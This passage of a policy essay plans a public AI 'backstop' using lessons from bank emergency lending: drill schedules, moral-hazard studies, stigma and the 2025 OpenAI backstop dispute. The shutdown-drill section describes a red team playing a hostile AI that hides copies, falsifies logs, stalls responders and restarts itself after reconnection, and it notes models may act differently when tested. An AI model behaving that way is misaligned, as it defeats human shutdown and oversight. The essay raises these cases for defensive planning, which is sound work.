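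In July 2023 the federal banking regulators urged banks to keep contingency plans that they could carry out. Their nonbinding guidance said that a bank that counts on the discount window should arrange its collateral beforehand and regularly practise borrowing small amounts. In May 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said the Fed was considering a requirement for larger banks to keep enough collateral ready to cover part of their uninsured deposits.

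### A drill schedule

Somani and colleagues, CNAS, and Zhang and colleagues all recommend regular exercises. These are usually tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario, as the planners of the national computing reserve did in 2024. They are a good way to discover that two agencies each expect the other to act. But a tabletop exercise would not have helped Silicon Valley Bank much, because its managers could have said they would borrow from the Federal Reserve without testing whether they could. An AI backstop also needs small, real uses of each capacity, like the practice loans.

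The intervals and limits below are judgements, which an agency should revise after a year of results.

| What to rehearse | How often | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced call to the duty officer, a developer and a cloud company, often at night or on a weekend | Monthly | Nobody who can pause a system answers within 15 minutes |
| Claiming 5 per cent of the reserved chips and analysing a realistic attack log on them | Every three months | No useful results within four hours, or the model refuses the work |
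| Finding and stopping every copy of a test model | Every three months | Any copy still running after two hours |
| Preparing a 72-hour shutdown order with written reasons | Every six months | No valid order within an hour, including when the usual official is away |
| Running a hospital or utility on its substitute model | Every six months | The substitute takes more than two hours to start, or staff cannot do essential work with it |
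| Calling up outside specialists | Yearly | Fewer than 20 start work within a day, or any lack the access they need |
| Full exercise with companies and allied governments, including restoring the service | Yearly | The team misses a deadline above, or reconnects a system that is still unsafe |

The simple drills should be the most frequent. A procedure that fails half the time has a 1 in 2 chance of passing a single yearly drill, but only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing 12 monthly drills in a row. The full exercise is still necessary because small weaknesses add up. If a response has five steps and each works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole response works only 59 per cent of the time.

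An outside examiner should set the pass marks before the drill and judge the results, so that a team cannot loosen the test to get a better result, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it changed the assumptions in its risk model. A team that fails should repeat the drill within a month. If it fails again, officials should plan without that capacity. A cloud company that twice fails to hand over its chips, for example, should lose its fee until it succeeds.

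Zhang and colleagues recommend reviews that look for causes without blaming individuals, which encourages the people closest to a mistake to describe it honestly. Such reviews are compatible with penalties for failed drills if the penalties fall on the organisation. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a failed drill has a reason to make the drill easier.

### Testing a shutdown without stopping the service

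A team can rehearse most of a shutdown on a copy of the service that has no customers. The team should use the real procedure, with the same staff, credentials and telephone numbers, and finish by turning the copy off.

The examiner can improve this test by hiding harmless dummy copies of the model around the company's systems. Suppose she hides 20 and the team finds 18, or 90 per cent. If the team also finds 45 real copies that were missing from the company's register, there are probably about 50 such copies in total, so around five are still out there. This estimate is too low if the real copies are harder to find than the dummies, but it is much better than assuming that the search found everything. OpenAI could have missed its last checkpoint by making that assumption.

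The team should test the live service gradually. If a model serves 200 hospitals, the team can move two of them to the substitute for an hour, turn off the machines that had been serving them, and check that staff can still work. The original model stays available on other machines in case they cannot. Later drills can move 10 hospitals, then 50. Some faults appear only when the substitute carries the full load, so once a year the team should move every hospital at a quiet time, except units where a brief interruption could hurt a patient. The original should keep running without users until the drill ends so that it can take them back within minutes.

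These drills assume that the model does not resist. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in real use, so a drill in which the model obeys is little evidence of what would happen if it disobeyed. Once a year, a separate group should play a hostile system in an isolated environment, moving copies around, falsifying logs and sending the responders plausible reasons to wait. The group should also leave behind a program, like the one Gruetzemacher imagines, that restarts a dummy copy as soon as the team reconnects the network.

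## Terms of help: moral hazard and stigma

In 1867, the year after Overend failed, Thomson Hankey warned that Bagehot's doctrine would lead bankers to rely on the Bank of England's cash. *Bagehot for Central Bankers* traces the quarrel to an article in *The Economist*, which Bagehot edited. Bagehot replied that his critics could not point to any other large store of spare cash in London.

Hankey was thinking about the years before a panic and Bagehot about the panic itself, so both could be right. A backstop's terms have to leave people with a reason to be careful beforehand without making them hesitate to ask for help when they need it. Terms that are too generous cause moral hazard, while terms that are too harsh or too public may cause stigma, which is reluctance to use an emergency facility because using it signals weakness.

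### What banks do when they expect a rescue

It is hard to show that expecting a rescue makes banks careless, because the authorities only rescue banks that are already in trouble. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) uses German regional politics to get around this problem. Its data cover all recorded rescues and distressed closures of German banks from 1995 to 2006. Rescues were less common around state elections, for example, and more common in states that had recently rescued many banks. These factors affect a bank's chance of rescue but should not otherwise affect how it lends. The paper uses them to estimate each bank's chance of rescue, and finds that banks with a higher chance got into trouble more often. Raising the expected chance from one standard deviation below the average to one above increased the probability of distress from 6.6 per cent to 9.4 per cent.

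The method would give misleading results if regional politics also affected lending directly, which is possible because local politicians often sit on the boards of German banks.

The working paper behind the article, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011), also tested what supervisors could do about the problem. Measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissing them, reduced the extra risk. Penalties on the bank reduced it less, and warnings and restrictions on the bank's business did not reduce it.

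Removing a guarantee provides a cleaner test. Germany's savings banks had a public guarantee until July 2001, when the European Union ordered the government to withdraw it because it was an unfair subsidy, not because of a financial crisis. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, studied 452 savings banks and about 88,000 of their business customers. After the change, the banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers, and the average borrower's credit score improved by 7.7 per cent. The average loan shrank by 17.5 per cent, and interest rates rose by 0.88 percentage points even though the remaining borrowers were safer. German banks that had never had the guarantee showed none of these changes.

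A guarantee may also make a bank more careful, because it raises profits and so gives the owners more to lose. Lower profits may have pushed Overend into riskier lending after 1858. On balance, the guarantee made the German savings banks less careful, but some small firms lost their credit when it was removed.

*Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compares banks that the American government agreed to help in the rescue of 2008 with similar banks that it turned down. The programme invested $205 billion in banks. Compared with rejected banks, approved banks became 4.9 percentage points more likely to grant mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income. They also moved towards riskier company loans and securities. Their capital, the cushion against losses that regulators watch most closely, rose by 13.6 per cent relative to their assets. But their risk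 of default rose by 21.4 per cent, because they had chosen riskier assets within each category that the regulators measured.

Some banks won approval but never received the money, and they increased their risk about as much as banks that received it. This suggests that knowing the government would help them mattered more than the cash. But the government may instead have approved banks whose risk was about to rise anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by matching approved banks with rejected ones in similar financial condition, and by using banks' political connections to predict approval. The result held with both methods, though neither can exclude every hidden difference between approved and rejected banks.

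### Cheap loans to weak banks

The ECB followed Bagehot's rule fairly closely during Europe's debt crisis. It lent without limit, charged more than private lenders did, and accepted collateral that had been good before the crisis. But it was generous about how much a bank could borrow against each security. At the end of 2010, a bank could borrow €96 from the ECB against €100 of five-year Portuguese government bonds, but only €90 on an important private exchange. Banks got no such advantage when they borrowed against safe German bonds.

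Drechsler, Drechsel and colleagues studied weekly records of European Central Bank (ECB) loans to banks from August 2007 to December 2011 in *Who Borrows from the Lender of Last Resort?* (2016). Once the debt crisis began in May 2010, weak banks borrowed more than strong ones. A bank whose pre-crisis credit rating was one standard deviation lower was 11.2 percentage points more likely to borrow. Weak banks also pledged riskier collateral, and some used the loans to buy more debt from troubled governments. About a third of the troubled government debt pledged at the ECB moved from strong banks to weak ones.

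Runs do not explain this well, because the pattern also appeared among banks in countries that had no runs. A more likely reason is that the shareholders of a nearly bankrupt bank keep the profit if a gamble succeeds and lose little more if it fails. Governments may also have pressed weak banks to buy their debt. Drechsler and colleagues do not conclude that the loans did more harm than good, since without them a government might have defaulted or the euro might have broken up.

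The Greek debt crisis exposed a weakness in Bagehot's test for collateral, under which a central bank accepts whatever bankers readily took in ordinary times. Greek government bonds passed that test in 2007. By early 2010 the main private exchange had stopped accepting them, but the ECB was still lending more than 90 per cent of their value. The ECB would have been right to ignore the market if it had merely been panicking, but Greece's creditors took heavy losses in 2012. An AI backstop would make a similar mistake if it supplied chips to keep a model running because the model had passed its safety tests a year earlier.

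### Taking the same risk together

A firm can also raise its chance of rescue by taking the same risks as everyone else. Farhi and Tirole (2012) note in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* that many rescue measures, such as cutting interest rates, affect the whole economy. Part of the cost is the same however many firms need help, so the authorities act only when many do.

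Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Suppose a rescue costs the government 100 units regardless of how many firms it helps, and each failure would do 30 units of harm. The government will let three firms fail, because the harm is only 90, but it will rescue four, because the harm would be 120. A firm that fails after taking an unusual risk will probably fail alone and get no help, while one that fails after taking a popular risk will fail alongside others and be rescued.

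Breaking large banks into smaller ones would achieve nothing in their model, because the small banks could still fail together. They recommend limiting short-term debt instead, and having supervisors watch risks across the whole industry as well as at each firm. This is theory, but it fits Duchin and Sosyura's evidence that the approved banks added mostly assets that would lose value if the whole economy did badly.

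AI customers could face the same temptation. Suppose 95 hospitals use a popular model and five use a slightly more reliable rival. If the popular model fails, ministers will have to find a substitute. If the rival fails, they may leave the five hospitals to manage alone. The promise of help then pushes hospitals towards the popular model, which makes the next outage larger. To prevent this, the backstop should offer help on the same terms however many hospitals an outage affects. It could also charge hospitals a higher membership fee if they share a model with many other members.

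### The argument over 2020

Critics of the Federal Reserve's 2020 lending argue that it protected companies that had borrowed too much and the investors who financed them, and taught both to expect help again. If the promise to buy bonds worked like a put option, as Gilchrist and colleagues suggest, investors received valuable insurance without paying for it. The Mercatus Center's *Last Resort Lending* places such programmes in a longer trend towards larger interventions. Federal Reserve lending averaged less than $250 million a day in the five years before August 2007 and exceeded $400 billion in October 2008.

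No company caused the pandemic, so defenders of the 2020 programmes reply that there was no carelessness to reward. But companies had chosen how much debt to carry into the crisis. Hospitals likewise do not cause cyberattacks, but they choose whether to keep a backup.

It is hard to measure how much extra risk the 2020 promise encouraged, because it supported the whole market and left no rejected firms for comparison. Judging by the studies of banks, it probably encouraged some. But the promise may also have saved sound companies from failing, and that benefit has to be weighed against later carelessness.

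### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer can take a precaution that costs 10 and cuts the risk of an accident from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. An accident would cost the developer 200, so the precaution lowers the developer's expected loss from 20 to 8. The developer takes the precaution because this saving of 12 is more than the cost of 10.

Now suppose the government creates a free backstop that halves all the losses from an accident, including the developer's own. The precaution saves the developer only 6, so the developer stops taking it. Accidents do half as much harm but happen two and a half times as often, so the public is worse off. If the developer has to pay 100 whenever it uses the backstop, an accident costs it 200 again and the precaution is worth taking.

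| | Cost of an accident to the developer | Saving from the precaution | Does it take the precaution? | Expected harm, as a share of the harm from one unaided accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 200 | 12 | Yes | 4% |
| Free backstop | 100 | 6 | No | 5% |
| Backstop with a charge of 100 | 200 | 12 | Yes | 2% |

But a charge of exactly 100 gives the developer no reason to call for help, because dealing with the accident alone would also cost it 200. With a higher charge, the developer would stay silent and the public would lose the benefit of the backstop. With a charge below about 67, the developer would skip the precaution. A charge of 80 works, because an accident with help then costs the developer 180, which is less than the cost of managing alone but enough to make the precaution worth 10.8.

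The government can widen this range by charging for the accident instead of the help. If the developer owes 100 after any serious accident, it pays 200 in total with help and 300 without, so it will call for help. It may then try to hide the accident, but this is harder than not calling.

### Which capacities weaken caution

Free help makes a developer careless only if it reduces the developer's own losses. A response team that stops a runaway system protects the public, but it also spares the developer lawsuits and lost customers, so the developer should pay for some of that benefit. Reserved compute that keeps hospitals running mainly protects the hospitals, and it changes the developer's incentives only if the developer would otherwise have had to compensate them.

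In the second case, the hospitals may become the careless ones, because a hospital that can rely on the public reserve has less reason to pay for a substitute model and practise using it. Refusing to help unprepared hospitals would punish their patients, so the reserve should help these hospitals and charge them more afterwards.

A shutdown order has the opposite effect. It costs the developer money, which encourages precautions but may also encourage concealment. Suppose reporting a fault leads to a suspension that costs the developer 50. If the developer hides the fault, officials have a one in four chance of finding out, in which case they impose the same suspension plus a penalty. Hiding the fault is cheaper on average unless the penalty is more than 150. If the suspension lasts only 72 hours and costs 10, a penalty of just over 30 is enough to make reporting cheaper.

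A short first order therefore helps officials learn about faults and limits the damage from their own mistakes. It is also a weaker punishment for carelessness, but the developer would still be liable for any harm it caused.

### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that a federal "backstop" could help attract investment for the company's data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* reports that many people took this as a request for government support. Hours later Friar wrote that the word had "muddied the point", according to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. The next day Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But it had asked the government to extend manufacturing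 incentives to data centres.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, promised there would be no federal bailout. He pointed out that America had at least five major developers of frontier models, so others would replace any that failed. Officials confirmed that a financial backstop was "not on the table", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

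People use the word "backstop" for two very different things: a guarantee for data centres, which would protect OpenAI's lenders and shareholders, and a reserve that keeps hospitals running after a model fails. A government could let a developer go bankrupt and still pay an administrator to run its models for a few weeks while customers move elsewhere.

*Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) rejects the comparison with banks, because technology companies fail all the time and none is too big to fail. This is a good argument when one company fails alone. But in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published on 18 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it.

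Outsiders cannot easily test a claim about OpenAI's intentions, but Farhi and Tirole's model applies even if no company planned on a rescue. If the main developers all borrow heavily to build data centres and expect the same growth in demand, a single shortfall could bring down several of them together. The other four companies Sacks counted might then be unable to take over from the fifth.

The argument became more heated in 2026. In July, Naked Capitalism's *Will the Trump Admin Buy Into OpenAI & Save Softbank?* (2026) said Altman had offered the government a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI. Kyrylenko (2026) objected in a conservative magazine article, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, that government stakes in AI would concentrate more power in Washington. On the left, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You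 On’ Moment* that Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing to rescue the industry. Hauser's campaign group, the Revolving Door Project, followed on 20 November with *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), which asks Democrats to rule out public money for a bailout under any circumstances.

A government stake would create a conflict of interest, because an official who ordered a shutdown would also reduce the value of public property. The stake could still be a fair price for help, as the one in AIG arguably was, but the government should then sell it quickly and give the shutdown authority to officials who don't manage it.

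Ruling out a bailout in advance would reduce moral hazard if investors believed it, but they have good reason not to. Dam and Koetter observe that a regulator cannot credibly announce its rescue policy, because it will save a bank that is too big to fail whatever it said before. In the Open Markets Institute report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. The most useful preparation might be a backstop for the public, because ministers will find it much easier to let an AI developer fail if hospitals and power companies can keep working without it.

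### When banks would rather pay more than ask for help

For decades many banks have avoided borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window. Before 2003 the window charged less than the market rate, so a bank first had to show that it had exhausted its other sources of money. Anyone who learned of a loan could conclude that the borrower was in difficulty. The Federal Reserve then raised its rate above the market rate and stopped questioning financially strong borrowers, but they still avoided the window when the crisis began in August 2007. Madigan, a senior Federal Reserve official, noted in a speech that Bagehot seemed not to have foreseen this problem (Madigan 2009).

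The fear sustains itself. Suppose 10 banks in 100 are weak. If eight weak banks and two sound ones use the window, 80 per cent of users are weak, and investors are right to be suspicious of them all. That makes sound banks even more reluctant to borrow. If 30 sound banks use it alongside the eight weak ones, only 21 per cent of users are weak, and borrowing is a much weaker sign of trouble.

In December 2007 the Federal Reserve tried to get many banks to borrow at once by auctioning loans through the Term Auction Facility. Banks applied together, and competition set the interest rate. The winners had to wait three days for the money, so taking part did not suggest a desperate need for cash. No bank could win more than a tenth of the total, so a fully subscribed auction had at least 10 winners. The auctions attracted large bids from the start. In *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort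 Policies*, Hu and Zhang explain why banks were more willing to borrow this way than through the Fed's ordinary lending, using a model in which banks know more about their own health than investors do.

The auctions also made stigma measurable. Every winner paid the lowest successful bid, and banks could get a similar loan from the discount window at a published rate. A bank that cared only about cost should never have bid above that rate, because it might then pay more than the window charged, and if it bid less and lost, it could still borrow from the window. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) found that more than half of the bidders bid above the window's rate. Banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points extra to avoid the window, and about 1.26 points after Lehman's bankruptcy. On a one-year loan of $1 billion,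 these premiums would cost $4.4 million and $12.6 million.

Banks had some reason to fear that their borrowing would be discovered. The press had reported which banks used the discount window in August 2007, and the Federal Reserve published weekly totals for each of its districts. A loan in a small district was easier to trace, and Armantier and colleagues found more stigma among banks outside New York.

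Later reforms have not ended the stigma of borrowing from the discount window. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve cut the window's rate and stopped publishing totals by district, and the eight largest American banks borrowed together to show that doing so was not shameful. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) reports that banks still sometimes paid other lenders more than the window's rate between 2014 and 2024. This became common eight months before the bank failures of March 2023 and had declined little a year after them.

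During the 2023 turmoil, the average bank that overpaid for loans had already placed enough collateral with the Federal Reserve to borrow about three-quarters of the money from its discount window, so lack of preparation does not explain the overpayment. Banks that overpaid were also more than three times as likely to fail, whereas those that used the window were less likely to fail than a typical bank. The extra payment is an imperfect measure of reluctance to use the window, because lenders also charge weak banks more. But the pattern suggests that some of the banks most in need of help were among the most reluctant to ask for it.

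### Stigma in an AI crisis

A hospital might delay calling a response team because it fears frightening its patients, and a developer might delay because it fears a shutdown order or how its customers and investors will react.

Stigma acts like an extra charge for using the backstop, except that nobody collects it. In the worked example, the developer would call for help if the charge for using the backstop was 80. If calling also does 50 of damage to its reputation, the total cost with help rises to 230, compared with 200 for coping alone, and the developer will not call. Officials who ignore stigma when setting the charge will set it too high. It is again better to charge 100 for the accident whether or not the developer calls, because calling then costs 250 in total and staying silent costs 300.

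Regular drills should reduce stigma, because a call to the response team attracts less attention if every hospital and developer makes one several times a year. The banks' experience suggests that drills alone will not be enough, since many banks that were ready to borrow still avoided the discount window. An AI backstop could also start some help automatically. If the reserve offers every hospital a substitute as soon as a widely used model fails, no hospital has to admit that it needs one.

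Auctions would be too slow during an attack, but they might suit the rush for defensive capacity after a discovery of many software flaws. The reserve could offer chips to groups of companies every few days and cap each company's share so that every auction has many winners. Hospitals and small utilities might need a separate allocation, because richer companies would outbid them.

Secrecy is harder to arrange in an AI crisis than in banking. The Federal Reserve now publishes the names of discount-window borrowers after two years. An AI response team could keep a hospital's name private for a similar period, while publishing the flaw the attackers used so that others could protect themselves. It could not keep a developer's name private if the developer's model was dangerous, because the model's users would need to know at once. The promise of a short first shutdown and a heavy penalty for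 concealment would probably do more to encourage developers to call for help.

A developer might hesitate to call for help if the response team could also punish it. Drechsler and colleagues nevertheless favour putting bank supervision and emergency lending in one institution. The ECB could not restructure the weak banks that were using its loans to take more risk, because national supervisors had that power. An AI response team would similarly need to know which developers had poor controls. One compromise is to let the team see the regulator's records but bar the regulator from using a developer's call for help as evidence when it sets a fine, provided the developer called promptly. The regulator could still fine the developer on other evidence.

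### Charges, liability, entry conditions and vagueness

| Terms | Effect on caution | Effect on asking for help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for help | Encourages it if high enough | Discourages calls if too high | The user may be unable to pay |
| Liability for the accident | Encourages it | Little effect if the debt is the same either way | Slow, and limited by what the company owns |
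| Entry conditions | Requires it directly | Encourages calls from members who are ready | Companies may meet the test without becoming safer |
| Deliberate vagueness | Weak unless officials often refuse | Discourages calls | Nobody can rely on the backstop |

Charges and liability both fail when the harm is greater than the company's wealth. A developer with assets of 1,000 has little more to lose from an accident that does 10,000 of harm than from one that does 1,000. If it is already close to bankruptcy, it might even gamble, as the weak European banks did. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring developers to buy insurance or pay into a fund in advance, with higher payments for riskier systems. The payments must fall when a developer takes real precautions, because a flat fee gives a careful developer no advantage.

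Entry conditions take effect before anyone has suffered harm. A developer might have to keep a register of running models, log its alerts and pass shutdown drills before it could join the backstop. Duchin and Sosyura found that the rescued banks improved the ratio that regulators watched while taking risks it did not capture. A developer could likewise improve its score on a published safety test while running more dangerous experiments internally. It is harder to fake compliance in a surprise drill with an outside examiner.

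A government also can't, in practice, exclude a developer that fails the conditions. If a non-member's AI agents attack a hospital, the response team still has to stop them. Membership should therefore affect how much a developer is billed and how soon, but never whether the public gets help. The government could also require large developers to join, which would prevent careless ones from staying out.

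Dam and Koetter's finding about managers suggests a further condition for help. An accident may cost a company's shareholders billions while the executive who ignored the alerts keeps her job. The terms could require developers to hold back part of senior managers' pay for several years, and cancel it if those managers concealed a fault or skipped a required precaution. This should not apply to engineers, who need to feel safe reporting faults.

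Deliberate vagueness means refusing to tell anyone in advance whether they will get help. Bank of England governors did this after 1866. Dam and Koetter's modern argument for it is that a regulator whose promises are not credible can limit moral hazard only by being unpredictable. Vagueness also costs nothing to administer, and officials do not have to measure anybody's precautions.

But it works only if officials refuse help very often. In the worked example, a developer that expects free help half of the time faces an average loss of 150 from an accident. The precaution saves it 9, less than the cost of 10. It takes the precaution only if its chance of help is no more than one in three. Even then, expected harm is about 3.3 per cent of the unaided loss, compared with 2 per cent under a well-chosen charge, because the developer gets no help in most accidents.

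Unexpectedly refusing to rescue a firm may not restore discipline either. Hett and Schmidt used the relationship between the prices of financial firms' debt and shares to gauge how much creditors still worried about each firm's risk. Creditors' concern weakened after the rescue of Bear Stearns and almost disappeared after Lehman failed. They may have concluded from the chaos that the government would never let another large firm fail, and the rescue of AIG the next day gave them a reason to think so.

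Vagueness does the most damage where the backstop's value depends on people trusting it. The 70 hospitals that could wait a week for a substitute will wait only if they are sure of getting one. The government should therefore publish exactly what it will do for hospitals and other essential services, and who will pay, but it owes no such promise to a developer's shareholders.
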